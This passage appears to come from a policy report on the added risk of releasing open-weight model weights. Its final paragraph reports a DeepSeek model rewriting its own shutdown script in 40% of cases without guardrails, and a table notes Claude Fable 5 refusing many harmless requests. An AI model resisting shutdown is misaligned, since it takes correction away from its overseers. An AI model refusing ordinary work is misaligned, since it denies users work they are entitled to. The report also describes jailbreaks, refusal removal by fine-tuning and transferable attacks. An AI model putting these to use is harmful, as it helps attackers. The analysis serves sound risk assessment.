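The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reached a compatible conclusion about the previous version, GLM-5.2. The model appeared more resistant to jailbreak prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

The critics mostly accept that GLM-5.3's refusals are easy to remove but disagree about how much this matters. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The lack of known attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is only weak evidence that attackers aren't using the model, because a month is a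 short time and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on private hardware.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). That is a reason to accept some added risk from open models, and it doesn't depend on the risk being small.

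Running GLM-5.3 takes data-centre hardware, which may deter some misuse that its refusals can't prevent. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe expects this obstacle to shrink as criminals start selling hosted access to open models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. He argues that attackers faced serious friction before GLM-5.2 came out but can now run long hacking tasks without anyone watching. He also complains that restricting Mythos kept the best tools from defenders.

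### What repair is worth

A jailbreak of a hosted model can stop working at any time. Suppose a criminal group wants a year of help from a closed model, each jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work, and the host blocks each one after two weeks. The group would need 26 jailbreaks, or 182 hours of work, and would risk exposure with every new account. If an open-weight model could do the same job, the group could remove its refusals once for $1,200, or download a copy from someone who had already removed them.

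If the host took six months to notice each jailbreak, two would last the whole year, and an organised group could easily manage the 14 hours of work they would take. How quickly a host detects misuse can therefore matter as much as how hard the model is to jailbreak, but public tests almost always measure the difficulty of jailbreaking. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but the repair began with a report from Amazon's researchers, who weren't trying to stay hidden, so it gives little idea of how soon Anthropic would have noticed a criminal using the same method.

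A host can shorten the delay by having people look for jailbreaks continuously. OpenAI describes UK AISI's work on its biological safeguards as a continuing collaboration that isn't tied to a particular launch. It also has a round-the-clock team to respond to newly discovered jailbreaks of Astra. Anthropic runs a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Even excellent defences on a hosted model protect a capability only until someone else offers that capability without them. UK AISI expects this to happen because developing a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time. In its view, safeguards exist to create an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know a capability is coming but criminals can't yet use it easily. On cyber tasks that period may be short, since UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*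 puts the best open models only four to seven months behind closed ones. Publishing a model's weights ends the buffer early only if the model is stronger than every existing open one.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Some hosts let customers fine-tune a closed model, which gives an attacker one of the main advantages of holding the weights. In *Illusory Safety* (February 2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI tested how much protection was left. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for fine-tuning at the time. They also fine-tuned an open-weight DeepSeek model for comparison.

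Before the attack, all four models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. The attack got past OpenAI's and Anthropic's screening of training examples, while Google hadn't blocked harmful examples at all. At that time, a closed model that customers could fine-tune was hardly any safer than an open one against someone who knew how to carry out the attack.

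But Murphy and colleagues concluded that the companies hosting the three closed models could have stopped the attack on all of them with a simple filter on the models' answers, and complained that the companies barely seemed to be trying. The same filter wouldn't have protected the DeepSeek model from anyone running it on their own machine. The team also warned that nobody knew how to guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks. It recommended assessing every model that outsiders can fine-tune, open or closed, as if it would help with any request as well as it could.

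Hosts now describe stronger checks, including the tests of finished models covered in the first section. These should catch a model that openly complies with harmful requests, but they could miss one that behaves well on the test questions. OpenAI's decision to close its service, whatever the reasons, removes a route to misuse that the publisher of an open-weight model can't remove.

A host can also limit fine-tuning to its weaker models. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation, so an attacker who removed its refusals got much less help than Anthropic's best model could have given. A developer comparing an open release with a hosted one should therefore specify which model customers could fine-tune and what checks would apply. UK AISI warns that fine-tuning services can introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix. A developer that offers fine-tuning without strong checks may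 already have given up much of the protection it would lose by publishing the weights.

### Attacks that carry over from open models

Publishing a model's weights can also make closed models easier to attack, if jailbreaks developed on the public weights work on them too. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that this could happen with several closed models of the time. Models trained on similar text to refuse similar requests may share weaknesses, and a closed model's host has little chance to notice an attacker who is finding them in private.

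The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this effect is now fairly small for the best-defended closed models. The prompt that worked on GLM-5.3 in 64% of runs failed on Claude. Fixed disguises almost never worked on Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, and a jailbreak reused unchanged from another model is also a fixed attack. In UK AISI's comparison, a public jailbreak was enough for the first model, but the second required a new one. But UK AISI found that basic jailbreaks anyone can find still work on some recent systems, so attacks from open models may still work well on poorly defended services.

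All of this evidence is indirect. The prompt in the GLM-5.3 study didn't come from searching the model's weights for a weakness, and the other tests weren't designed to measure transfer. An attacker might also use an open model to find a promising starting point and then adapt it to the closed one, which would save time even if the original attack failed there.

Hosted classifiers probably explain some of the change since 2023. To work on a closed model, an attack that succeeds on an open one has to get past both the closed model's refusals and classifiers whose weights nobody has published. A developer could lose that advantage by releasing the filter it uses on its own service, because outsiders could then practise against it in private, even if the hosted model stayed closed. Publishing a different filter would still help honest companies protect their own copies of open models, without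 giving attackers the hosted filter to study.

A developer could measure fairly directly how much releasing its weights would help people attack closed models. One team would attack several hosted models with the help of the unpublished weights, and an equally skilled team would attack the same models using only weights that are already public. If the first team did no better, the release would add little to the danger for closed models. The companies running those models would need to agree to the test. The developer should also include its own hosted models, because a smaller open version of a closed model is especially likely to share its weaknesses.

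## Choosing the baseline for added risk

To judge how much danger a release would add, a developer has to compare two futures, one in which it publishes the weights and one in which it doesn't. Marginal risk is the difference between them:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. Marginal risk is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it, so it is negative if the release helps defenders more than it helps attackers. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. People who agree on this formula can still disagree about what the world would look like without the release.

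### Working through one threat

Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to the use of AI to search for flaws in software:

1. **Name the threat.** Attackers use a model to find flaws they can exploit. They range from lone hackers to governments, with very different resources.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already have tools that search for flaws automatically, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
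3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders run similar tools, protect their systems in several layers, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.** In February 2024 the team knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Language models can also improve the tools that defenders use and help them notice attacks.
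6. **State the assumptions.** The team assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that stronger models wouldn't greatly favour attackers.

The team's low estimate of the added risk depended heavily on step 6. If attackers get the best tools soon after defenders do, or if defenders waste their head start, the same steps lead to a higher estimate.

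### Four baselines for the same model

Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks once someone has removed its refusals. How much risk its release adds depends on what an attacker would have used instead.

| What the attacker would otherwise use | Tasks completed without the release | Tasks added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10 | 50 |
| Best open-weight model already out, stripped | 50 | 10 |
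| Closed model as deployed | 16 | 44 |
| Closed model after a jailbreak | 72 | 0 |

The last row adds nothing because an attacker who already has a better tool will keep using it.

The baseline depends on the attacker, so no one can simply pick the last row to support publishing the model or the first row to oppose it. Without the release, attackers would still have search engines, older open models and closed models, and each would use the best of these they could manage. Suppose 10 of 100 attackers can keep a closed model jailbroken, and the other 90 use the stripped open model. The release doesn't help the first 10 but lets each of the other 90 complete 10 more tasks, for an average gain of 9 tasks per attacker.

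Web search was a natural baseline in early 2024, when few models could do much that a search engine couldn't. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies that found language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. A developer that still uses web search as its baseline will wrongly count help that people already get from other models as an effect of its own release.

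Kapoor and colleagues also allow releasing the weights to be compared with offering the same model through an API, which is the right comparison if the developer would otherwise host the model. That baseline should still include anything attackers could do with other tools.

A model that only matches existing ones can still add risk by making attacks cheaper. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could make 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was less capable, but that may not matter to an attacker looking for the weakest of many targets.

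### Stripped models against stripped models

A comparison can also mislead if the two models aren't tested in the same condition. Suppose the invented model completes 6 of the 100 tasks as released, because it refuses most of them. The best existing open model completes 20 as released and 50 when its refusals are stripped out.

- Both as released: 6 − 20 = −14
- New model as released, old model stripped: 6 − 50 = −44
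- Both stripped: 60 − 50 = +10

The first two comparisons make the release look harmless or even helpful. The third shows what the release offers someone willing to remove the refusals or download a copy without them. The first still applies to casual misusers who never look for such a copy, so a developer might report it separately.

Testers also need to give both models the same tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and put similar effort into getting the best performance from each. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it didn't tune its methods to them.

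*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides a real example of how the choice of baseline changes the estimate of added risk. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model in July 2026, shortly before its weights were due to be released. One test required a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over 10 attempts. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model in June, had reached step 11, and the leading closed US models averaged 28.5 steps.

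Kimi K3 added six steps compared with GLM-5.2, and in one attempt it completed the whole attack. It was 11.5 steps behind the closed models. But the institutes had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure what they could do, and the public versions have those safeguards on. If the safeguards stopped every attempt, someone relying on a closed model would complete no steps, and Kimi K3 would add 17. The institutes didn't test this, but they found that Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

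The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers gave each model its initial access, so the number of steps doesn't translate directly into harm. The results do show a problem with Tse and colleagues' proposal to base the scrutiny of a release on how close the model comes to the best closed models. They recommend only lighter measures for a model well below that level. Kimi K3 was well below it in July but still gave attackers more than any earlier open model had. Their framework also sets absolute limits, which could catch such a model, but its distance from the best closed models is a poor guide to the risk it adds.

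### How small increases add up

A developer that always compares its model with the latest open release can call every increase in risk small. Suppose each release may raise the risk by up to 5% over the one before. After ten releases at that limit, the risk is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Bengio and colleagues warn that increases that each look acceptable can compound in this way. Tse and colleagues want developers to review regularly whether the threshold should change in light of the overall trend.

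Recent increases in capability have been much larger than 5%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% and Kimi K3 at 32%, a third higher. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, another 70% higher, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The score had more than doubled in about two months, an increase that would have taken 17 releases at 5% each.

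The three scores may not be fully comparable, because the last comes from the model's launch and not from the two institutes. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Doubling a test score doesn't necessarily double the risk. The added risk might be small if the extra attacks exploit only flaws that everyone has already patched, or large if the model can now complete an attack without an expert's help.

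A developer can reveal the cumulative increase by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on a particular date. In the 5% example, the tenth developer would report an increase of 5% over the last release and 63% over the starting point. Reporting the second figure prevents the starting point from moving up unnoticed with every release, though it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 also uses two baselines.

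### If others will publish anyway

Developers can reply that they have no control over what others publish. If a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, withholding their own may deprive honest users of it without stopping anyone else. Uren made a similar point about closed models in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), arguing that open-weight models had already caught up with them.

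Uren predicted the trend correctly but was a little early. The most serious kind of browser attack gives the attacker full control over what the target runs. In the July tests, Kimi K3 achieved this in none of 41 tasks, while the leading closed models achieved it in 20 on average. In August, about four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to that model on Anthropic's browser test. Other developers did publish, but the restrictions still delayed wide access by several months.

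The reply therefore reduces the harm a developer should attribute to its own release, but not to zero. Suppose a release would cause an extra $10 million of damage a month until someone else published an equal model. If that would happen in four months anyway, the release adds $40 million of damage. If four months and a year are equally likely, the expected damage is 0.5 × $40 million + 0.5 × $120 million = $80 million. These figures assume that the release doesn't help competitors catch up, although they could study the weights or build on them.

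The reply also works better for developers whose models trail the best open model than for the developer in the lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general capability index. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, scored 323. Amazon could fairly argue that a stronger open model was already available, at least in general ability, but Moonshot couldn't, because no open model had scored higher than its own.

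If every leading developer publishes because it expects the others to, their predictions will come true whether or not any of them would have published first. The reply is a reasonable argument about what one company can achieve alone, but it doesn't reduce the 63% total. Only governments, or developers acting together, could limit the total.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The time open models take to match closed ones roughly indicates how long a capability is available only behind a host's safeguards. UK AISI estimated this gap for cyberattacks in July 2026, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI, did the same in October. Raschka measured the gap in general ability, as Epoch AI had done in May. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, compares the length of the tasks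 models can complete.

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated network attacks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ability on Epoch AI's combined index | 6–7 months |
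| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability on an index by Artificial Analysis, a testing company | About 3 months |

These figures cover different abilities and different models, so they don't show that the gap shrank from seven months in the summer to three in December. UK AISI did find a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

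Even for one model, the estimated lag behind closed models depends on the test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about six months behind overall, matching a closed model from December 2025, and about four months behind on cyber tasks, matching one from February 2026. UK AISI also put it four months behind on short cyber tasks, but nearly seven months behind on the simulated network attack. UK AISI trusts the short-task estimate more because the institute had only a few simulated networks.

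Tests that developers can see in advance may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. A ranking can also suggest a different gap than a lag in months does. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on its main index when Moonshot launched the model on its API in October. On the separate index that Raschka used to compare models over time, Kimi K3.1 Pro only matched Fable 5.1.

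The gap between open and closed models depends on the date of measurement too. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open model. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, 29 days later. Companies may also have reached the same score earlier with private models, so the public gap can understate how much warning they had.

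A developer worried about cyberattacks should use a cyber estimate, even though the general figure from December is newer. None of these estimates measures the gap for biological weapons, and UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

### What a few months buy defenders

According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders who got early access to Mythos Preview from Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. That is a substantial benefit, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the update.

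Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws at once and can fix 1,500 a month. After three months, 5,500 are still open, after four months 4,000, and after seven months none. Attackers could therefore get a capable open model before or after most of the repairs, depending on whether the shortest or longest estimate of the gap is right. The real repair rate would also vary, since a browser can update itself within days while a hospital may run old equipment for years.

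Publishing fixes can help attackers. In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Defenders who use a delay only to find and publish more fixes could give attackers more of these openings. It would be better to use the delay to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would still help after the next open model came out.

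Open models can also help with this work. ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 major software projects.

A delay of a few months helps much less against biological threats. Bengio and colleagues list DNA-order screening and stockpiles of vaccines and medicines among the possible defences, and governments are unlikely to complete either in the three to seven months covered by these estimates.

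### Adding robustness evidence to the sum

Evidence about how well safeguards work changes both sides of the comparison. Let *c* be the number of dangerous tasks a model can complete without safeguards, and *s* the share of that ability an attacker can get despite them. The attacker gets *s* × *c* from each model, so a release adds

*s* × *c* for the new model − the highest *s* × *c* already available

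or nothing, if the result is below zero. In the invented case, attackers can strip both open models completely, so *s* is 1 for each. They get 60 tasks from the new model and 50 from the old one. The closed model could complete 80 tasks, but its host's safeguards limit attackers to a fifth of that, or 16. The release adds 60 − 50 = 10.

Because *s* is already 1, a new white-box attack on the model awaiting release does not change the estimate of added risk. A safeguard that reliably withheld half the model's ability, even from people with the weights, would reduce that estimate to zero, because attackers would get only 30 tasks from the new model, fewer than from the old one.

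A jailbreak that unlocked 90% of the closed model's ability would give attackers 0.9 × 80 = 72 tasks, so the new model would again add nothing. Better hosted safeguards have the opposite effect. If no comparable open model existed and the host cut the attackers' share from 90% back to 20%, the added risk of publishing the new model would rise from 0 to 60 − 16 = 44 tasks. The open release would look worse only because the host had made the world safer, so there was more protection to lose.

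This gives a company that offers both kinds of model a bad incentive, since it could make an open release look safer by neglecting the safeguards on its hosted model. Comparing the release with a reasonably well-protected closed model, as well as with the closed models on the market, would remove that advantage.

The calculation changes again when a host repairs a jailbreak. If the repair takes three weeks, the hypothetical release adds nothing during those weeks and 10 tasks during the other 49 weeks of the year, an average of 9.4 tasks over the year. A developer that measured the baseline on the day of the jailbreak would have estimated the added risk as zero.

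## What developers tested before releasing weights

To estimate the added risk of releasing a model's weights, a developer has to find out before release what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. OpenAI made the most detailed public attempt in its study of gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues published on 5 August 2025, the day the company released the model.

### OpenAI's two questions

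OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules, to sort dangerous capabilities into levels. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they would have had anyway. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could push the model up to that level, and whether the altered model could do more than the open-weight models people already had.

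Whether a model reaches High and whether it adds much to the risk from existing open models are separate questions. gpt-oss could have reached High without adding much risk if another open model had already reached it. It could also have been the most dangerous open model while staying well below High, if all the others had been weak. Wallace and colleagues gave added risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. That reasoning is debatable, since being unable to intervene is at least as good a reason to be stricter about whether the model reaches High.

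The framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The team left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from High capability in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. It expected someone to disable the model's refusals, because earlier research, including the work by Che's and Qi's teams described above, had shown several ways to do this to open models. Refusals would also have kept testers from seeing what the model could do. After this training, gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general science questions.

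OpenAI then tried to raise the model's ability at harmful tasks. For biology, it trained the model on specialist material and on using a web browser for research, which had helped earlier models. For cybersecurity, it used 264 challenges from hacking competitions. OpenAI assumed an attacker who was skilled and well funded but couldn't have trained a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. It didn't release the altered versions. It ran the tests on a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss, so the scores don't describe the published model exactly.

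The team compared the results with three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. It didn't give the other open models any harmful training. It estimated how DeepSeek's model would do with a web browser by testing a commercial research tool that seemed to be built on that model.

### The biology results

The main biology results came from four tests.

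| Test | What it measures | Experts' score | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how, by multiple choice | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
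| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an unpublished procedure went wrong | Set by 12 experts with PhDs | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The altered model answered written questions well but was much worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory work. Most of its improvement came from losing its refusals and learning to use the browser. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't help.

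SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from new technology, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, two of gpt-oss's three open rivals, because SecureBio finished before those models came out.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether filtering the training data had made a difference. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. The two models did about equally well on biology once OpenAI had trained away their refusals. O'Brien's team used a much stronger filter, which tried to remove a whole subject, so this result is only weak evidence against thorough filtering.

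### The cyber results

The original gpt-oss never refused a request in OpenAI's cyber tests, so removing its refusals could not have improved its scores there. A 100% jailbreak success rate on those tasks would therefore not have helped OpenAI judge how dangerous the model was.

Extra training barely helped either. The model did slightly better on professional hacking challenges, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and every version scored no higher than o3. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, which require a long series of steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

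The altered model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned good approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues think cyber training did little because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long tasks in general. They tried several other ways to improve its performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

Repeated attempts were more promising for an attacker. The team estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker could tolerate that many failures when searching downloaded software for flaws, but would probably set off an alarm long before the 367th try when breaking into a live company network.

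### From the results to the release

OpenAI answered its first question largely by comparing the altered gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The altered gpt-oss was a little weaker than o3 overall, so gpt-oss was presumably below High as well. But the margin in biology can't have been large. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that it treated as High in biology.

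Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered but would not significantly advance it. On most tests, at least one other open model scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss without browsing. The comparison is flawed on the Gryphon test because the team used jailbreaks to get answers from the other models but left gpt-oss's refusals in place. The altered version of gpt-oss, which gives a fairer comparison on that test, did no better than the others.

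OpenAI wrote that the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". It also considered the likely threats and the available safeguards. The decision didn't rely on gpt-oss refusing harmful requests, so a new attack that only removed refusals would have given OpenAI no reason to decide differently.

### What METR could check

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release and published an account of its review in October 2025. OpenAI wanted METR's recommendations to be relevant to catastrophic risk, to improve the tests or draw out more capability, and to take OpenAI staff no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR didn't assess gpt-oss as a whole or advise on whether to publish the weights.

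METR and other outside reviewers worked from an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and records of how o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI first tried the method, behaved in the tests. They could therefore look for gaps in the plan, but their review can't show whether another team would have elicited stronger capabilities from gpt-oss.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In the most consequential ones, it asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten experts. That result meant the test could strongly affect whether a model counted as High. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated models' performance, then reran every model. It also added training material that resembled the test, specified more clearly what kind of attacker it had in mind, and reported the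 model's scores with only its refusals removed.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table shows eight, including five of the six urgent ones. METR considers the sixth only partly addressed, which may explain the difference. METR had asked OpenAI to state what would make a model High, including which experts' scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It didn't reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them.

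This gap is serious because outsiders can see that the altered gpt-oss scored a little below o3, but not how far either model was from the threshold. Scoring two points higher on ProtocolQA might have been harmless, or it might have put gpt-oss over the threshold.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the draft study and the published one. The comparison covered OpenAI's response to the recommendation on thresholds, so readers lost information on the point METR still considered unresolved.

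The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. The start-up intends no harm, but the published model could be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested.

### Why a failed attempt gives only a lower bound

A team's worst-case result is only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. If *T* is the testers' best score and *A* is the best score any attacker could reach, then

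*T* ≤ *A*

as long as attackers can do everything the testers did. If *T* is above the danger threshold, *A* must be too, and the developer has its answer. If *T* is below the threshold, *A* could be on either side.

The risk a release adds is harder to estimate, because it depends on the difference between two models and testers have only a lower bound for each. Suppose the danger threshold on some test is 70. Testers get a score of 60 from a new model and 55 from the best existing open model, so the release seems to add 5 points. A year later, someone finds a method that raises the new model's score to 75 and the old one's to 58. The release therefore added 17 points, and the new model was already over the threshold when it was released.

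The error can also go the other way. If the testers worked hard on the new model and hardly at all on the old one, equal effort might have raised the old model from 55 to 62, and the release would have added nothing. OpenAI was probably closer to this case, since it gave harmful training only to its own model. Wallace and colleagues say they underestimated the other open models for this reason, so they may have overstated gpt-oss's lead. That makes their answer to the second question more reassuring. It doesn't affect the first, because whether gpt-oss could reach High doesn't depend on how other models score.

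A developer can strengthen a negative result by showing how the score changed with more testing effort. If ten times the effort adds one point, it is reasonable to doubt that a little more would add twenty. OpenAI had some evidence of this kind, since extra attempts at biology questions and several alternative cyber methods achieved little. But a score that levels off under one method can still rise under another. OpenAI's team suggested, for example, that further training on the biology documents it had filtered out might raise scores further.

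### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026. Because Inkling was not among the strongest models of its time, the company focused on the second of OpenAI's questions, whether releasing the weights would add materially to the risk that open models already posed. The company describes three kinds of test, which it also ran on its smaller model.

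The company's own tests had three parts. The first measured the models' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The third paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models.

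Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling, and each had its own subject:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's rules on general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable people, including users at risk of suicide or eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
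- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was under test.

This was broader than METR's review of gpt-oss because the outsiders worked with the model itself, but much of it had little to do with open weights. For example, how a model treats a distressed user matters just as much when a company hosts the model. Permanent public access could matter most for the subjects FAR.AI covered.

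The third part was a fine-tuning study meant to reveal the worst the models could do. Thinking Machines Lab used "refusal-suppressed variants", which refuse less, to estimate hidden capability in weapons and cyberattacks (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The card gives no scores for these variants and doesn't describe the budget or the training.

The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. The published scores make this plausible for general ability. The open-weight GLM-5.2 already scored higher than Inkling on hard academic questions (40.1% to 29.7%) and command-line tasks (82.7% to 63.8%). Those scores don't directly measure biology or hacking. They also don't cover audio, and the card gives no audio results for other open models, so the scores can't show whether Inkling's ability to understand speech made misuse easier. The company says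 it considered that possibility.

The card also compares refusals. One part of FORTRESS uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and another uses harmless requests. StrongREJECT is a separate test that uses harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (open) | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
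| GLM-5.2 (open) | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

These models score almost the same on StrongREJECT. A developer that reported only that score could present DeepSeek-V4-Pro as safe as Claude Fable 5, although the two are 60 points apart on the adversarial prompts. FAR.AI's jailbreaks, described earlier, worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost every time. Fable 5's low score on harmless requests fits Anthropic's decision to block many requests that were probably innocent.

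Inkling did well on adversarial prompts for an open model, but this is little evidence of how a version without refusals would behave. Its developers acknowledge in the model card that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play, and they advise companies to add their own filters. Filters help a business building a chatbot but don't stop anyone from misusing the downloaded weights.

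Even compressed, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is too much for a home computer, but other companies sell access to it.

Thinking Machines Lab used a different order for its next model. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published on 5 November, announced that the model was available through the company's own service and that the company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Holding the weights until testing is done is sensible, but a week leaves little time to act on a bad result, since even the changes METR could ask for at OpenAI had to fit into 14 business days.

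### Testing the hosted model and the download separately

OpenAI and Thinking Machines compared a model with an altered version of itself. Concordia AI's November 2026 evaluation of a DeepSeek model compared the same model with and without its provider's guardrails. The guardrails cut the model's attempts to rewrite its own shutdown script from 40% of cases to 12%. A developer that tested only its hosted service could have wrongly expected the 12% rate from the downloaded model, which runs without those guardrails.

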